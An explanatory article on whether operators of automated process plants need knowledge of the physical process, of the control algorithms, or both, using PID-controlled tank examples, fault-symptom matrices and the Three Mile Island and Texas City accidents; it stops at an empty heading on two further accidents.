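# What Operators of Automated Industrial Plants Need to Know: The Process or the Algorithm

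## What does a plant operator supervise, and what are the two kinds of knowledge?

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works, power stations and waterworks, make a product by moving, heating, mixing and separating materials, mostly liquids and gases. Automatic controllers hold the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near chosen values. Operators monitor the plant from a control room and step in when the controllers cannot handle a problem.

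That work draws on two kinds of knowledge: knowledge of the physical plant and knowledge of the algorithms that run it or diagnose its faults. An algorithm here is a method of calculation that turns sensor readings into a command or a diagnosis. Training time is short, and no one can learn everything about a large plant and its algorithms, so how much an operator needs to know about each is a practical question.

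### A control room in miniature

For example, Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, described a simulator they had built at the University of Twente for research on operator training. It imitates a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Steam heats a mixture of about 40 per cent alcohol and 60 per cent water to boiling point as it flows into the column, and a heater at the bottom keeps the liquid boiling. Vapour rich in alcohol rises to the top, where a condenser turns it back into liquid, which collects in a tank. Part of it leaves as product, at about 85 per cent alcohol, and the rest flows back into the column as "reflux". The leftover liquid, mostly water, drains from the bottom as residue.

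Six controllers run the column. Three govern flows (feed, residue and reflux), one governs the temperature of the incoming feed, and two govern the liquid levels in the column and the reflux tank. Each compares a sensor reading with a setpoint, the value at which it tries to hold the measured quantity, and moves a valve to close the gap. The calculation is short. The controller first works out the deviation D: the setpoint minus the reading, divided by the largest value the reading can take. It then sets the valve opening P, which runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open):

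P = C_p · D + C_i · ∫ D dt + C_d · dD/dt

The three constants differ from controller to controller. The first term responds to the current deviation, the second to the deviation added up over time, and the third to how fast the deviation is changing. Suppose a flow has a setpoint of 14 tonnes an hour, a reading of 20 and a maximum of 30. D is then −0.2, so the first term pushes the valve towards closing. The second term keeps growing as long as there is a deviation, so the valve keeps moving until the deviation disappears or the valve reaches the end of its travel. Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

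The operator sees one of three screens at a time. An overview shows the column, the tank and the pipes, with the setpoint, reading and valve position of every controller. A second screen has separate graphs of one controller's reading and valve position over the past fifteen minutes, beside the current figures for all six controllers. The third lists repairs in progress. When a reading crosses an alarm limit, a horn sounds and the controller's frame flashes red. The operator can then change a setpoint, switch the controller to manual and move the valve directly, or send a repair crew.

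### Detection, diagnosis and compensation

Jelsma and Bijlstra divide fault management, which means coping with a failure, into at least three phases. Detection means noticing an alarm, or noticing without one that the plant is not behaving as expected. Diagnosis means finding the cause. Compensation means stabilizing the plant, usually by calling for a repair and, where possible, controlling the plant manually in the meantime.

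Experimenters can put six faults into the simulator. A controller can stop working, so that its valve freezes in automatic mode. A controller can have the wrong constants, which makes the reading swing more and more widely. A valve can jam, or liquid can leak out. The alarm can stay silent when a reading is out of bounds, or sound when nothing is wrong. A problem can therefore lie in the physical plant, as with the jammed valve and the leak, or in the automation, as with the other four. The simulator's designers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often each fault occurs in a real plant.

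The simulator's procedure for a leak shows why the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. After acknowledging the alarm, the operator checks that the controller is in automatic mode and not already under repair. The operator then looks for swings in the reading, which would suggest wrong constants, and finds none. The valve has moved in the direction that should correct the deviation, which suggests that it isn't jammed. Yet the reading is not returning to its setpoint, and the valve has reached the end of its travel or is heading there. From this behaviour of the controller, the operator concludes that the plant has a leak. The second term of the formula explains why the valve runs to its limit.

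Outside a simulator with six possible faults, the rule is weak because the same symptoms can have other causes. A wide-open valve on a heating line, with the temperature still too low, could also come from a weak steam supply. To tell the two faults apart, the operator needs to know how the column itself behaves. In steady running, product plus residue must equal feed, and with a leak they add up to less. This is a mass balance, a check that what enters a unit equals what leaves it plus what accumulates inside.

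### The two kinds of knowledge and their parts

Process knowledge is knowing what flows where in the physical plant, what causes what, how fast, and within which safe limits. Algorithm knowledge is knowing what inputs an automated controller or diagnostic program uses, what it is designed to achieve, what it does, and what errors it makes. An operator can know some parts of either kind without knowing the others.

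| Kind | What it consists of | Example from the distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | Physics and chemistry that hold in any plant | Alcohol boils at a lower temperature than water |
| Plant-specific principles | The connections, causes, speeds and limits of this plant | The column can boil dry if more liquid leaves than enters |
| Procedure | A prescribed series of steps for a known situation | The sequence of checks for a leak |
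| Diagnostic rule | A learned link from a pattern of symptoms to a likely fault | Widening swings suggest wrong controller constants |
| Algorithm: present activity | What it is reading, aiming at and commanding now | The level controller is in automatic and opening its valve |
| Algorithm: limits | The conditions under which it fails | No valve position can make up for a leak |
| Algorithm: computation | How it turns readings into commands | The three-term formula |

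General theory and plant-specific principles together make up principle knowledge, which explains why the plant behaves as it does. Procedures and diagnostic rules are harder to classify. Someone who understands the column has to write them, but an operator can follow them without understanding it, and some, like the leak procedure, contain facts about the controller as well as the plant. These distinctions affect how to interpret the research. Jelsma and Bijlstra report that traditional training gives theory too much weight, but that may be true of lessons in thermodynamics and not of knowing which pipe feeds which tank.

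People seem to acquire the parts separately. Lancaster and Kolodner, in *Problem Solving In a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, compared student car mechanics at different stages. With experience, the students learned links between symptoms and failures, built fuller causal models of the car's systems, and developed better general troubleshooting procedures. Since all three grew together, the comparison cannot show which helped diagnosis most.

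*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes similar distinctions within knowledge of the algorithm. It recommends that operators understand the automation's goals, abilities and limitations well enough to predict its actions. It treats the automation's logic as a further item, with more detail available to operators who need it. An operator may know that a controller cannot compensate for a leak without knowing what an integral is.

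The word "process" is ambiguous here. O'Hara and colleagues use "processes of automation" to mean control algorithms and decision logic. Much of the literature on trust uses the word in a similar way. In *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), "process" means how the automation works, alongside its performance and its purpose. A finding in that literature about "process information" is therefore about knowledge of the algorithm, not of the physical process.

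### Why a supervisor needs two models

The reason for wanting both kinds of knowledge comes from control theory. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, have since applied her account to systems containing AI. The account rests on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a controller must contain a model of a system to control it effectively.

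The model may be in software or in a person's head, where it is called a mental model. Leveson argues that it must hold the same information in both cases: how the system's variables should relate to one another, what their current values are, and how the system can move from one state to another. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables. A PID controller on the distillation column has a setpoint, a reading and a few constants. That model doesn't represent leaks, so the controller responds to missing liquid as it would to any other deviation, by moving the valve. A person with a richer model has to recognise the leak.

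A person who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of the controller as well as a model of the plant. The operator of the column acts on the plant mostly through the controllers, by changing a setpoint, and reads the plant after the controllers have already acted on it. The operator needs a model of the plant to judge a controller's action, and a model of the controller to predict what a new setpoint will do and to tell whether a steady reading reflects a healthy plant or a valve working unusually hard. Leveson reports that poor understanding of automation is widespread among the people who supervise it and has contributed to many major accidents.

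Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, add two more models that the human must maintain, one of the environment and one of any other controllers, and describe how all of the human's models become inaccurate. A person who issues a command tends to assume that the equipment carried it out. In one of their cases, the cockpit crew of a military aircraft commanded the bomb bay door to close while a maintenance worker was holding it open with a mechanical lock. The command stayed pending for hours, and when the worker released the lock, the door closed and killed him. Software can go wrong in a similar way. If a pilot restarts an aircraft's collision-avoidance system in mid-air, the system begins with values suited to an aircraft on the ground.

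Training alone does not guarantee a correct model of the plant either. Leveson points out that designers work from ideals and averages, such as the average closing time of a valve, whereas the valves on site vary and age. Operators learn the designer's model through instructions and training, and then have to correct it from experience.

The theorem does not settle how detailed the operator's model must be, or whether the operator must remember all of it. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, apply the requirement to the human and the machine together, so a well-made display can hold part of the model. They also cite the principle that complex systems require complex controllers, so the operator has to deal with any of the plant's complexity that the designer or the machine does not.

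### Skills, rules and knowledge

Operators consult a mental model only some of the time. In 1983 Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as when an experienced operator holds a liquid level steady. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule or procedure to a situation the person recognises. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person sets a goal, uses a mental model to work out what different actions would do, and chooses a plan. Following a rule also takes knowledge, but only the third level involves reasoning about how the system works.

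An operator can use the same reading at more than one level. Rasmussen calls it a sign when it triggers a familiar rule, and a symbol when the person uses it to reason about causes. Moving from one use to the other is hard. To illustrate this, he quotes an operator's testimony about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The operator described interpreting a gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the designers had foreseen.

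Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by the same logic. Operators handle familiar events with practised skill. Rare events that designers anticipated have a procedure or an automatic response. Operators have to improvise when nobody anticipated the event, and Vicente and Rasmussen attribute most life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems to events of this kind. They describe a fault as a broken constraint, meaning that a relation found in a healthy plant, such as the mass balance, no longer holds. An operator who knows the relation can notice the break without having met that fault before. This is the main theoretical argument for process knowledge, and it is strongest for faults that the operator has not met in training.

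### Where the two compete, and where they depend on each other

The most obvious constraint is training time. In one experiment with the distillation simulator, people needed about eight hours of practice to handle four faults quickly and without error, on a column with only six controllers. Jelsma and Bijlstra consider it implausible to practise every possible procedure, so time spent learning how the controllers compute leaves less time for other training. Ordinary work provides little of the missing practice, because automation removes much of the manual control that once supplied it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation".

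Screen space is scarce too. The simulator's detailed display has one graph for the plant and one for the valve, and it can show them for only one controller at a time. Operators' attention may be the tightest limit. O'Hara and colleagues advise designers to minimize the work of monitoring and configuring automation, since an operator busy with the controllers has less attention left for the plant. Lee and See write that when complexity makes a complete understanding of automation impractical, trust guides how much people rely on it.

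Yet neither kind of knowledge works well alone. Jamieson and Vicente (2005), in *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces*, use control theory to analyze displays and find that some displays in nuclear plants blur distinctions the theory makes. O'Hara and colleagues give the simplest example of why a display should show both the automation and the plant around it. A controller maintains the water level in a leaking tank. As long as it can pump in enough water, the operators may not know that anything is wrong. When the pump can no longer keep up and the level falls, they have to decide quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed. Knowledge of the controller lets them check whether it is calling for more water, as it should when the level drops, and knowledge of the plant helps them work out where the water is going.

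## How can a fault be recognised from raw measurements when a controller is hiding it?

When a controller holds a tank's level steady, it hides the most obvious sign of a fault, which is a changing level. The fault usually still affects the flows and the valve position, and an operator can often work out the cause from these. The following example uses a simple tank with invented numbers.

### A leak that sets off no alarm

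Water flows into the tank at 20 tonnes an hour (t/h). The level controller cannot change this feed. It can only move the valve on the outlet pipe. The tank holds 10 tonnes for every metre of depth, and the setpoint is 2.0 m. In a healthy tank the valve is half open and lets out 20 t/h. The outflow is proportional to the opening, so the valve would pass 40 t/h if fully open. An alarm sounds if the level reading falls below 1.7 m or rises above 2.3 m. The mass balance is:

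10 × (rise in level, in metres an hour) = inflow − outflow − leak

Now the tank starts to leak at 2 t/h. If the valve stayed half open, the level would fall by 0.2 m an hour and set off the low alarm after an hour and a half. In automatic, the controller partly closes the valve as the level drops, so the alarm never sounds. The level reaches its lowest point, about 7 cm below the setpoint, after an hour, and within five hours it is less than 1 cm from the setpoint. From then on, 18 t/h leaves through the pipe and 2 t/h through the hole, with the valve at 45 per cent.

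### Why the level comes back

This controller uses the PID formula without its derivative term:

V = 50 + 50 · E + 25 · ∫ E dt

V is the valve opening in per cent, E is the level reading minus the setpoint in metres, and t is time in hours. This subtraction is the reverse of the one in the distillation simulator, because an outlet valve has to open when the level is too high.

To balance the leak, the valve has to close by five percentage points. With the term 50 · E alone, the valve would stay there only while the level was 10 cm low, so the level would stay that low for as long as the leak lasted, and an operator could notice it.

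The integral term keeps moving the valve until the level deviation is zero, so the leak shows up in the valve position instead of the level. A level that is 10 cm low for an hour adds −0.1 to the integral, which closes the valve by another 2.5 points. By the time the level is back at the setpoint, the integral is −0.2, and 25 times −0.2 gives the five points of closure.

The same thing happens in loops that don't control levels. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, gives the example of a blast furnace. The operator sets the temperature, and an automatic inner loop supplies whatever energy the furnace needs to reach it. If the furnace began to lose heat, the temperature could stay normal while energy use rose.

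The leak procedure that Jelsma and Bijlstra describe would not detect the leak in the tank, because it relies on a valve reaching the end of its travel. The tank's valve would shut completely only if the leak grew to 20 t/h.

### Different faults, same level reading

The table gives the readings after the controller has settled. The last two rows show flow meter faults, which an operator could mistake for a leak.

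| Situation | Level reading (m) | True level (m) | Inflow reading (t/h) | Outflow reading (t/h) | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tank | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Leak of 2 t/h | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 18 | 45% |
| Level sensor reads 0.5 m high | 2.0 | 1.5 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Outlet valve partly blocked | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Outflow meter reads 2 t/h low | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 18 | 50% |
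| Feed drops to 18 t/h, but its meter sticks at 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 18 | 45% |

To recognise the leak, the operator needs to know the process: the tank has only one pipe in and one pipe out, so the two flows should match when the level is steady. Knowledge of the algorithm explains why the level looks normal despite the leak. Without it, an operator might take the steady level as proof that no water is missing and blame the outflow meter. The valve position helps to distinguish a leak from a faulty meter, since a faulty outflow meter would leave the valve at 50 per cent.

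However, a stuck feed meter produces the same four readings as the leak. To tell them apart, the operator needs another measurement or a test, such as shutting both the inlet and the outlet for half an hour. The level falls by 10 cm if the tank leaks and stays the same if it doesn't.

The sensor fault is the hardest to see. Suppose the reading jumps from 2.0 to 2.5 m. The high alarm sounds, and the controller opens the valve to 75 per cent and drains the tank at 30 t/h. After about a quarter of an hour the alarm stops. Eventually the reading settles at 2.0 m, the flows balance again, and the valve returns to 50 per cent. The tank has lost 5 tonnes of water, and its true level of 1.5 m is below the low alarm limit. The low alarm stays silent because it uses the same faulty sensor.

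An operator who knows how fast the tank can fill would distrust the jump at once. Even with the outlet shut, a feed of 20 t/h raises the level by only 2 m an hour, so a rise of half a metre takes at least fifteen minutes. The mass balance is a second clue, because 5 tonnes more left the tank than entered it, yet the level reading ended where it began. Afterwards, it matters most to know that the control algorithm brings the *reading* to the setpoint, whatever the true level is, so a return to 2.0 m doesn't mean the problem has gone away.

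If the sensor instead drifts by half a metre over a week, even these clues disappear. The extra outflow averages 0.03 t/h, far too little to notice on an ordinary flow meter. If the tank drains by gravity, the valve position might give a faint hint, because shallower water pushes less hard on the outlet and the valve would have to open slightly further to pass the same flow.

When the valve is partly blocked, the level and both flows stay normal and only the valve opening changes. The blockage in this example cuts the flow at any given opening by a fifth. The operator needs process knowledge to recognise that 62.5 per cent is too far open for 20 t/h, and that a rise in pressure further down the pipe could have the same effect. The operator also needs algorithm knowledge to understand why the flow hasn't dropped. Nothing is out of bounds yet, but the fault matters because the valve can now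 pass at most 32 t/h, and the controller can't hold the level if the feed rises above that.

### Finding the faulty part of the loop

A control loop has four parts: a sensor, a controller, a valve or other device that acts on the plant, and the physical process itself. When a quantity is not holding at its setpoint, the fault could be in any of them, according to an instrumentation textbook's page on *diagnosing feedback control problems*. In a safety bulletin for plant workers, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) recommends checking the valve for simple causes, such as a leaking air line, and having the whole loop inspected if the problem persists.

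A training exercise, *process troubleshooting*, shows how an operator can narrow down the possible causes. Steam heats a chemical reactor, and the last batch was out of specification. The controller is in automatic with a setpoint of 175 °F (79 °C), but its temperature reading is 197 °F (92 °C). Its output is 0 per cent, which commands the steam valve to close fully. A separate thermometer nearby reads 195 °F.

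The two thermometers nearly agree, so the reactor is probably too hot and the sensor is probably sound. The controller is giving the right command, since closing the steam valve is the correct response to too much heat. Most likely the valve is letting steam through despite the command to close, though a reaction that gives off heat could also explain the temperature. The operator uses knowledge of the algorithm to rule out the controller and knowledge of the process to identify the reaction as a possible cause. The operator also has to remember that "0 per cent" is the position the valve was commanded to take, not its measured position.

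One fault can also hide another. In *When a 'Closed' Control Valve Isn't Closed*, Sloley describes a plant where water was getting into a tower. A water control valve was not sealing and leaked so much that it masked a second fault in the coalescer, a vessel that merges fine droplets so that two liquids separate. For suspected leaks of this kind, Sloley suggests closing the block valves, which isolate the control valve from the rest of the pipework, and estimating the flow from the change in level.

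In the example tank, the level should rise by 20 cm in six minutes with the outlet blocked. This check works even if the sensor reads half a metre too high, because a constant error cancels out when the operator subtracts one reading from another.

Switching the controller to manual also stops it from hiding the fault. If an operator puts the leaking tank's valve back to 50 per cent and leaves it there, the level starts to fall. The trade publication instrumentation.co.za describes a plant where levels had become unstable. Testers first checked a neighbouring level loop in automatic, and the control seemed to work quite well, if slowly. They then put the controller in manual and changed its output in steps, which shows how the process itself responds. The drawback of such tests is that operators can find it very difficult to control levels by hand, according to the article.

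### When one controller moves several valves

Some plants use multivariable controllers, which calculate the positions of several valves together from several readings. Suppose one controls a heated version of the tank, using the feed valve, the outlet valve and a steam valve to hold both the level and the temperature. The feed valve also passes 20 t/h when half open.

When the tank starts to leak at 2 t/h, the controller might split the correction evenly. It raises the feed to 21 t/h, cuts the outflow to 19 t/h and uses 5 per cent more steam to heat the extra feed. The feed valve moves to 52.5 per cent and the outlet valve to 47.5 per cent. Each change is small enough to look like a routine adjustment.

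If the designers gave priority to a steady outflow, then with the same leak the feed rises to 22 t/h, the outflow stays at 20 t/h, and steam use goes up by a tenth. An operator who looked only at the steam might suspect deposits on the heater.

In both cases the difference between inflow and outflow is 2 t/h, so the operator can use the mass balance without knowing the algorithm, as long as the meters are right. But to interpret the valve positions, the operator has to know which valves the controller may move and which deviations its designers most wanted to avoid. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes a similar burden from real-time optimization, in which software keeps recalculating a plant's best operating targets. Operators have to consider several linked variables at once to judge the plant's state or predict where it is heading.

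Symptoms also spread through the plant's physical connections. Kluge, citing Wickens and Hollands, reports that a severe failure in a nuclear power plant can change the status of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two. AIChE warns that trouble in several control loops at once may point to a deeper, more serious problem. An operator who treats the trouble in each loop as a separate, minor fault could miss it.

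### Diagnosis by pattern

Operators who know the right diagnostic rules don't have to reason from first principles every time. Embrey (2009), in *A Human Factors Approach to Managing Competency in Handling Process Control Disturbances*, recommends putting these rules in a fault-symptom matrix, with a row for each fault and a column for each symptom. The table below gives Embrey's example of an electric pump that moves liquid from a feed tank to a receiving tank. It leaves out the two tank levels, which are normal for every fault except the empty feed tank.

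| Fault | Pressure after pump | Pressure before pump | Flow | Motor current | Motor light | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor failed | Low | High | Zero | Zero | On | Silent |
| Power failure | Low | High | Zero | Zero | Off | Silent |
| Filter totally blocked | Low | High | Zero | Low | On | Rattling |
| Coupling sheared | Low | High | Zero | Low | On | Motor hum |
| Impeller eroded | Low | High | Low | Low | On | Motor hum |
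| Gate fallen off suction valve | Low | Zero | Zero | Low | On | Rattling |
| Empty feed tank | Swinging | Zero | Swinging | Low | On | Rattling |
| Cavitation | Swinging | Swinging | Swinging | Swinging | On | Rattling |

The coupling joins the motor to the pump, and the impeller is the rotating part that pushes the liquid. Cavitation means that vapour bubbles form and collapse inside the pump.

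Four pairs of faults each differ in only one symptom. A blocked filter and a sheared coupling differ only in the noise, and a failed motor and a power failure differ only in the motor light. A sheared coupling stops the flow, whereas an eroded impeller only reduces it. A blocked filter and a fallen gate differ only in the pressure before the pump.

The matrix also shows that pressures, levels and flows cannot distinguish the first four faults, because these readings are identical for all four. The motor current separates them into two pairs, and the operator then needs the motor light or the noise to tell the two faults in each pair apart. An operator in a distant control room without a microphone at the pump cannot tell the blocked filter from the sheared coupling on this evidence.

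Embrey values diagnostic rules because they are fast and take little effort, but they can lead people to confuse situations that share many symptoms. Under time pressure or stress, an operator may not look for the one piece of information that would separate them, and may assume a common, fairly harmless fault when the real one is rare and dangerous. Embrey suggests using the matrix to find such pairs in advance and teaching trainees additional symptoms that tell them apart.

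Process knowledge can explain a row that an operator would otherwise have to memorize. For example, a blocked filter and a fallen gate both stop the flow. If the gauge sits between the valve and the filter, a blocked filter leaves liquid pressing on the gauge, while a fallen gate cuts the gauge off from the feed tank. An operator who understands this can also see that the rule would fail at a pump with the gauge in a different place.

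A controller can make a correct matrix misleading. Suppose a controller holds a pump's flow steady by adjusting a valve downstream. When the impeller starts to wear, the controller opens the valve further and the flow stays normal. The symptom "low flow" appears only after the valve is fully open. The matrix for an automatically controlled plant therefore needs columns for valve positions, and possibly separate rows for early and late stages of a fault. Embrey notes that a matrix may have to record how symptoms change over time as well as how they first appear.

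### Time lags, noise and duplicate sensors

Real readings are less tidy than those in the tables, partly because of delays. Kluge writes that a control action may have no visible effect for seconds or minutes, so an operator who expects an instant response may wrongly conclude that it failed. Delays also complicate the mass balance. If the tank's feed rises to 22 t/h while the outflow is still 20 t/h, the difference is the same as with the 2 t/h leak, but the water is accumulating in the tank and the level rises by 0.2 m an hour. Operators therefore have to compare the flows with the change in level over the same period.

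Random noise in flow readings limits how small a leak they can reveal. Suppose each reading has a typical random error of 0.5 t/h. The difference between two readings then has a typical error of about 0.7 t/h, so a 2 t/h leak stands out but a 0.2 t/h leak doesn't. Averaging a hundred independent pairs of readings cuts the random error in the difference to about 0.07 t/h, small enough to find the smaller leak.

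Averaging does not remove a constant error, though. An inflow meter that always reads 1 per cent high also produces a difference of 0.2 t/h, so a difference that has appeared since last week is better evidence of a leak than one that has always been there.

A second level sensor would expose the fault that the tank's other readings don't show. If one sensor reads 2.0 m and the other 1.5 m, at least one is wrong, but the operator doesn't know which. A third sensor can show which if the sensors fail independently, but they may not. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a depth by assuming a certain density. If the liquid becomes 10 per cent lighter, all such sensors read about 10 per cent low, so they still agree. To notice that, an operator has to know how the sensors work and what could change the liquid. A sensor of a different type, such as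 a float, is a better check than another of the same type.

### Checks by sight, sound and touch

Sending someone to look is often the quickest way to resolve a doubt. Kluge describes field operators, who work out in the plant, as "human sensors" who check whether the instruments are right. They are usually first on the scene in a disturbance and can confirm or refute the figures on the control room's screens.

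At the example tank, a field operator could see a puddle, or read 1.5 m on a sight glass while the screen shows 2.0 m. At Embrey's pump, the operator could listen for rattling or a humming motor. At the overheated reactor, the pipe just after the steam valve should cool if the valve has really closed. The operator could check this by holding a hand near the pipe or, more safely, by using a portable thermometer.

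How much of the process people can observe directly depends on the industry. In some steelworks, operators can see the molten metal from the control room window. Oil refining is harder to observe, and according to Kluge, nuclear power is the least visible of the three. Radiation and toxic materials keep people away from some equipment. Even so, Kluge's list of operators' tasks includes walking through the unit, where possible, to maintain a "process feel".

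### How experienced operators monitor a plant

These checks take attention, and an operator cannot apply them to every tank and pump all day. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* reports that researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators at two working nuclear plants for more than 200 hours to find out how they choose what to look at. Roth adds in a talk on the research, *Finishing the Interface Design*, that both plants were in Canada. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer technology.

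Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, found that the displays were full of changes during normal operation. The main difficulty was picking out and following up the changes that mattered, rather than, as people often assume, watching a quiet display for a rare signal.

*A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) summarizes the study's explanation for the noise. At any time, some instruments or components were missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, so operators had trouble establishing what a normal reading was. The alarm system did not account for context, so the same alarm could mean that a component had failed or that someone was repairing it.

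Operators dealt with this by gathering information from many places. They scanned the panels, read the logs, talked to the outgoing shift, phoned colleagues in the plant and walked through the plant. They also adapted the control room to their needs, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes on the displays, made important information stand out and created information that the designers had not provided. Su and Yurcik mention new indicators and alarms, and physical reminders. On the example tank, a temporary alarm that sounds when the valve is less than 47 per cent open would detect the leak that the level alarm misses.

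These habits don't seem to depend on old equipment. For *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (2001), Vicente, Roth and Mumaw observed eleven operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. The operators used many similar strategies but mostly carried them out through different actions. At Darlington, a Canadian nuclear plant, operators had settled on their own set of displays for steady running at full power, according to *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions*. They didn't use the displays intended for upsets, because these lacked the information they needed.

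The field studies covered normal operation and did not test whether operators with better strategies find faults sooner. They do suggest that experienced operators use more than textbook knowledge of the process and the algorithm. To interpret a reading, they also need to know which sensors are currently unreliable and which valves are under repair. A smaller study of eight petrochemical operators also suggests this. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* reports that the study led the researchers to widen their definition of a mental model from an understanding of how something works to include how it fails and what workarounds people use.

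## What knowledge was missing in past accidents?

Experienced operators learn which sensors to distrust. Official investigations into major accidents show what can happen when a crew trusts a misleading sensor. Some of the reports give times and readings in enough detail that readers can work out what knowledge would have exposed the mistake.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Water under high pressure cooled the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the cooling loop, held water with a bubble of steam above it. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opened to let steam out.

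At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the plant lost the feedwater that normally carried heat away. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the news site BTW Media, coolant escaped for about two hours and twenty-two minutes before operators closed a second valve further along the line.

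A light in the control room suggested that the relief valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Operators with algorithm knowledge, in this case of what the light responded to, would not have been falsely reassured. Process knowledge offered another way to find the leak. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, a sump there was filling, and the coolant pressure was falling. An operator who asked where coolant would go if the valve were open could have connected these signs.

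The pressurizer's level reading was harder to interpret. Operators had learned that the level rises and falls with the pressure, because higher pressure squeezes the steam bubble. Devanney adds in *A Little Background* that the training simulator always behaved this way. The rule works as long as the cooling loop is intact. With a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, the pressure drops and water elsewhere in the loop begins to boil. The new steam pushes water into the pressurizer, so the level there can rise while the plant is losing coolant. The crew took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water.

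Their training made this mistake more dangerous. Instructors drilled operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, and the simulator stopped if a trainee let this happen. The crew cut back the emergency cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had kept it on. The operators knew a diagnostic rule but not the principle that explains when it fails, and more practice on the same simulator would only have strengthened their reliance on the rule.

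Another mistake that morning had little to do with knowledge of the process or the algorithm. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but missed two lights showing that closed valves blocked the flow. According to an account published by the American Institute of Physics, a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes.

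### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 52 m tall distillation tower after maintenance. For about three hours they pumped liquid in and let almost none out. The tower overflowed, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The tower's level gauge covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, later calculated the true levels. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives these figures:

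| Time | Gauge reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night shift's filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell while the level rose. The gauge measured the level by the buoyancy of an object hanging in the liquid. Once liquid covered the object completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, which dropped as the tower heated. The gauge was also miscalibrated. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* traces this to outdated data sheets, probably unchanged since 1975.

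The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed the reading because in earlier startups the level had dropped as liquid moved into the pipes and heat exchangers. Nobody had told him that the night shift had already filled them. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night but never did, and he took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The operating staff did not know the level at which that alarm should sound, so they were unlikely to notice that it had failed.

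The flow readings contradicted the gauge. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, which implied that the level in a tower of that size was rising by about 9 m an hour. The outflow reading was false because the outlet valve was shut, and with no outflow the level would rise by nearly 12 m an hour. That fits the CSB's reconstruction, in which the level rose from about 4 m to 20 m in the first 85 minutes after the restart.

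The operator had little help comparing inflow with outflow. The two were on different screens, and the system did not calculate a mass balance. BP's training had not covered the importance of mass balances or the danger of overfilling a tower, and the startup procedure did not explain the calculation. Both process knowledge and the display were therefore inadequate, and the investigation cannot show whether fixing only one would have prevented the accident.

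A mass balance would also have been a poor guide in the last few minutes. At 12:42 p.m. the operator, worried by the lack of outflow, began to open the outlet valve. By 1:04 more liquid was leaving than entering, but the level kept rising because the liquid expanded as it warmed. The hot outflow made this worse by heating the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. To foresee this, the operator would have had to think about volume and temperature as well as mass.

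Experience had taught the crew that a low level could damage the furnace, so they kept the tower fuller than the procedure required. In 19 startups over five years, including the last, the CSB counted more than 50 hours with the high-level alarm active and slightly more than five with the low-level alarm active. In 15 of those startups, the liquid rose above the gauge's range. Leveson argues that operators have to correct the designer's model from experience, but these operators' experience did not include the consequences of overfilling.

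Knowing the level controller's formula would have added little. The procedure called for automatic mode with a setpoint of 50 per cent, and the faulty reading stayed well above that all morning. So a working controller would probably have kept the outlet valve open. Operators often used manual mode during startups because the level tended to swing widely.

### Milford Haven, 1994, and Longford, 1998

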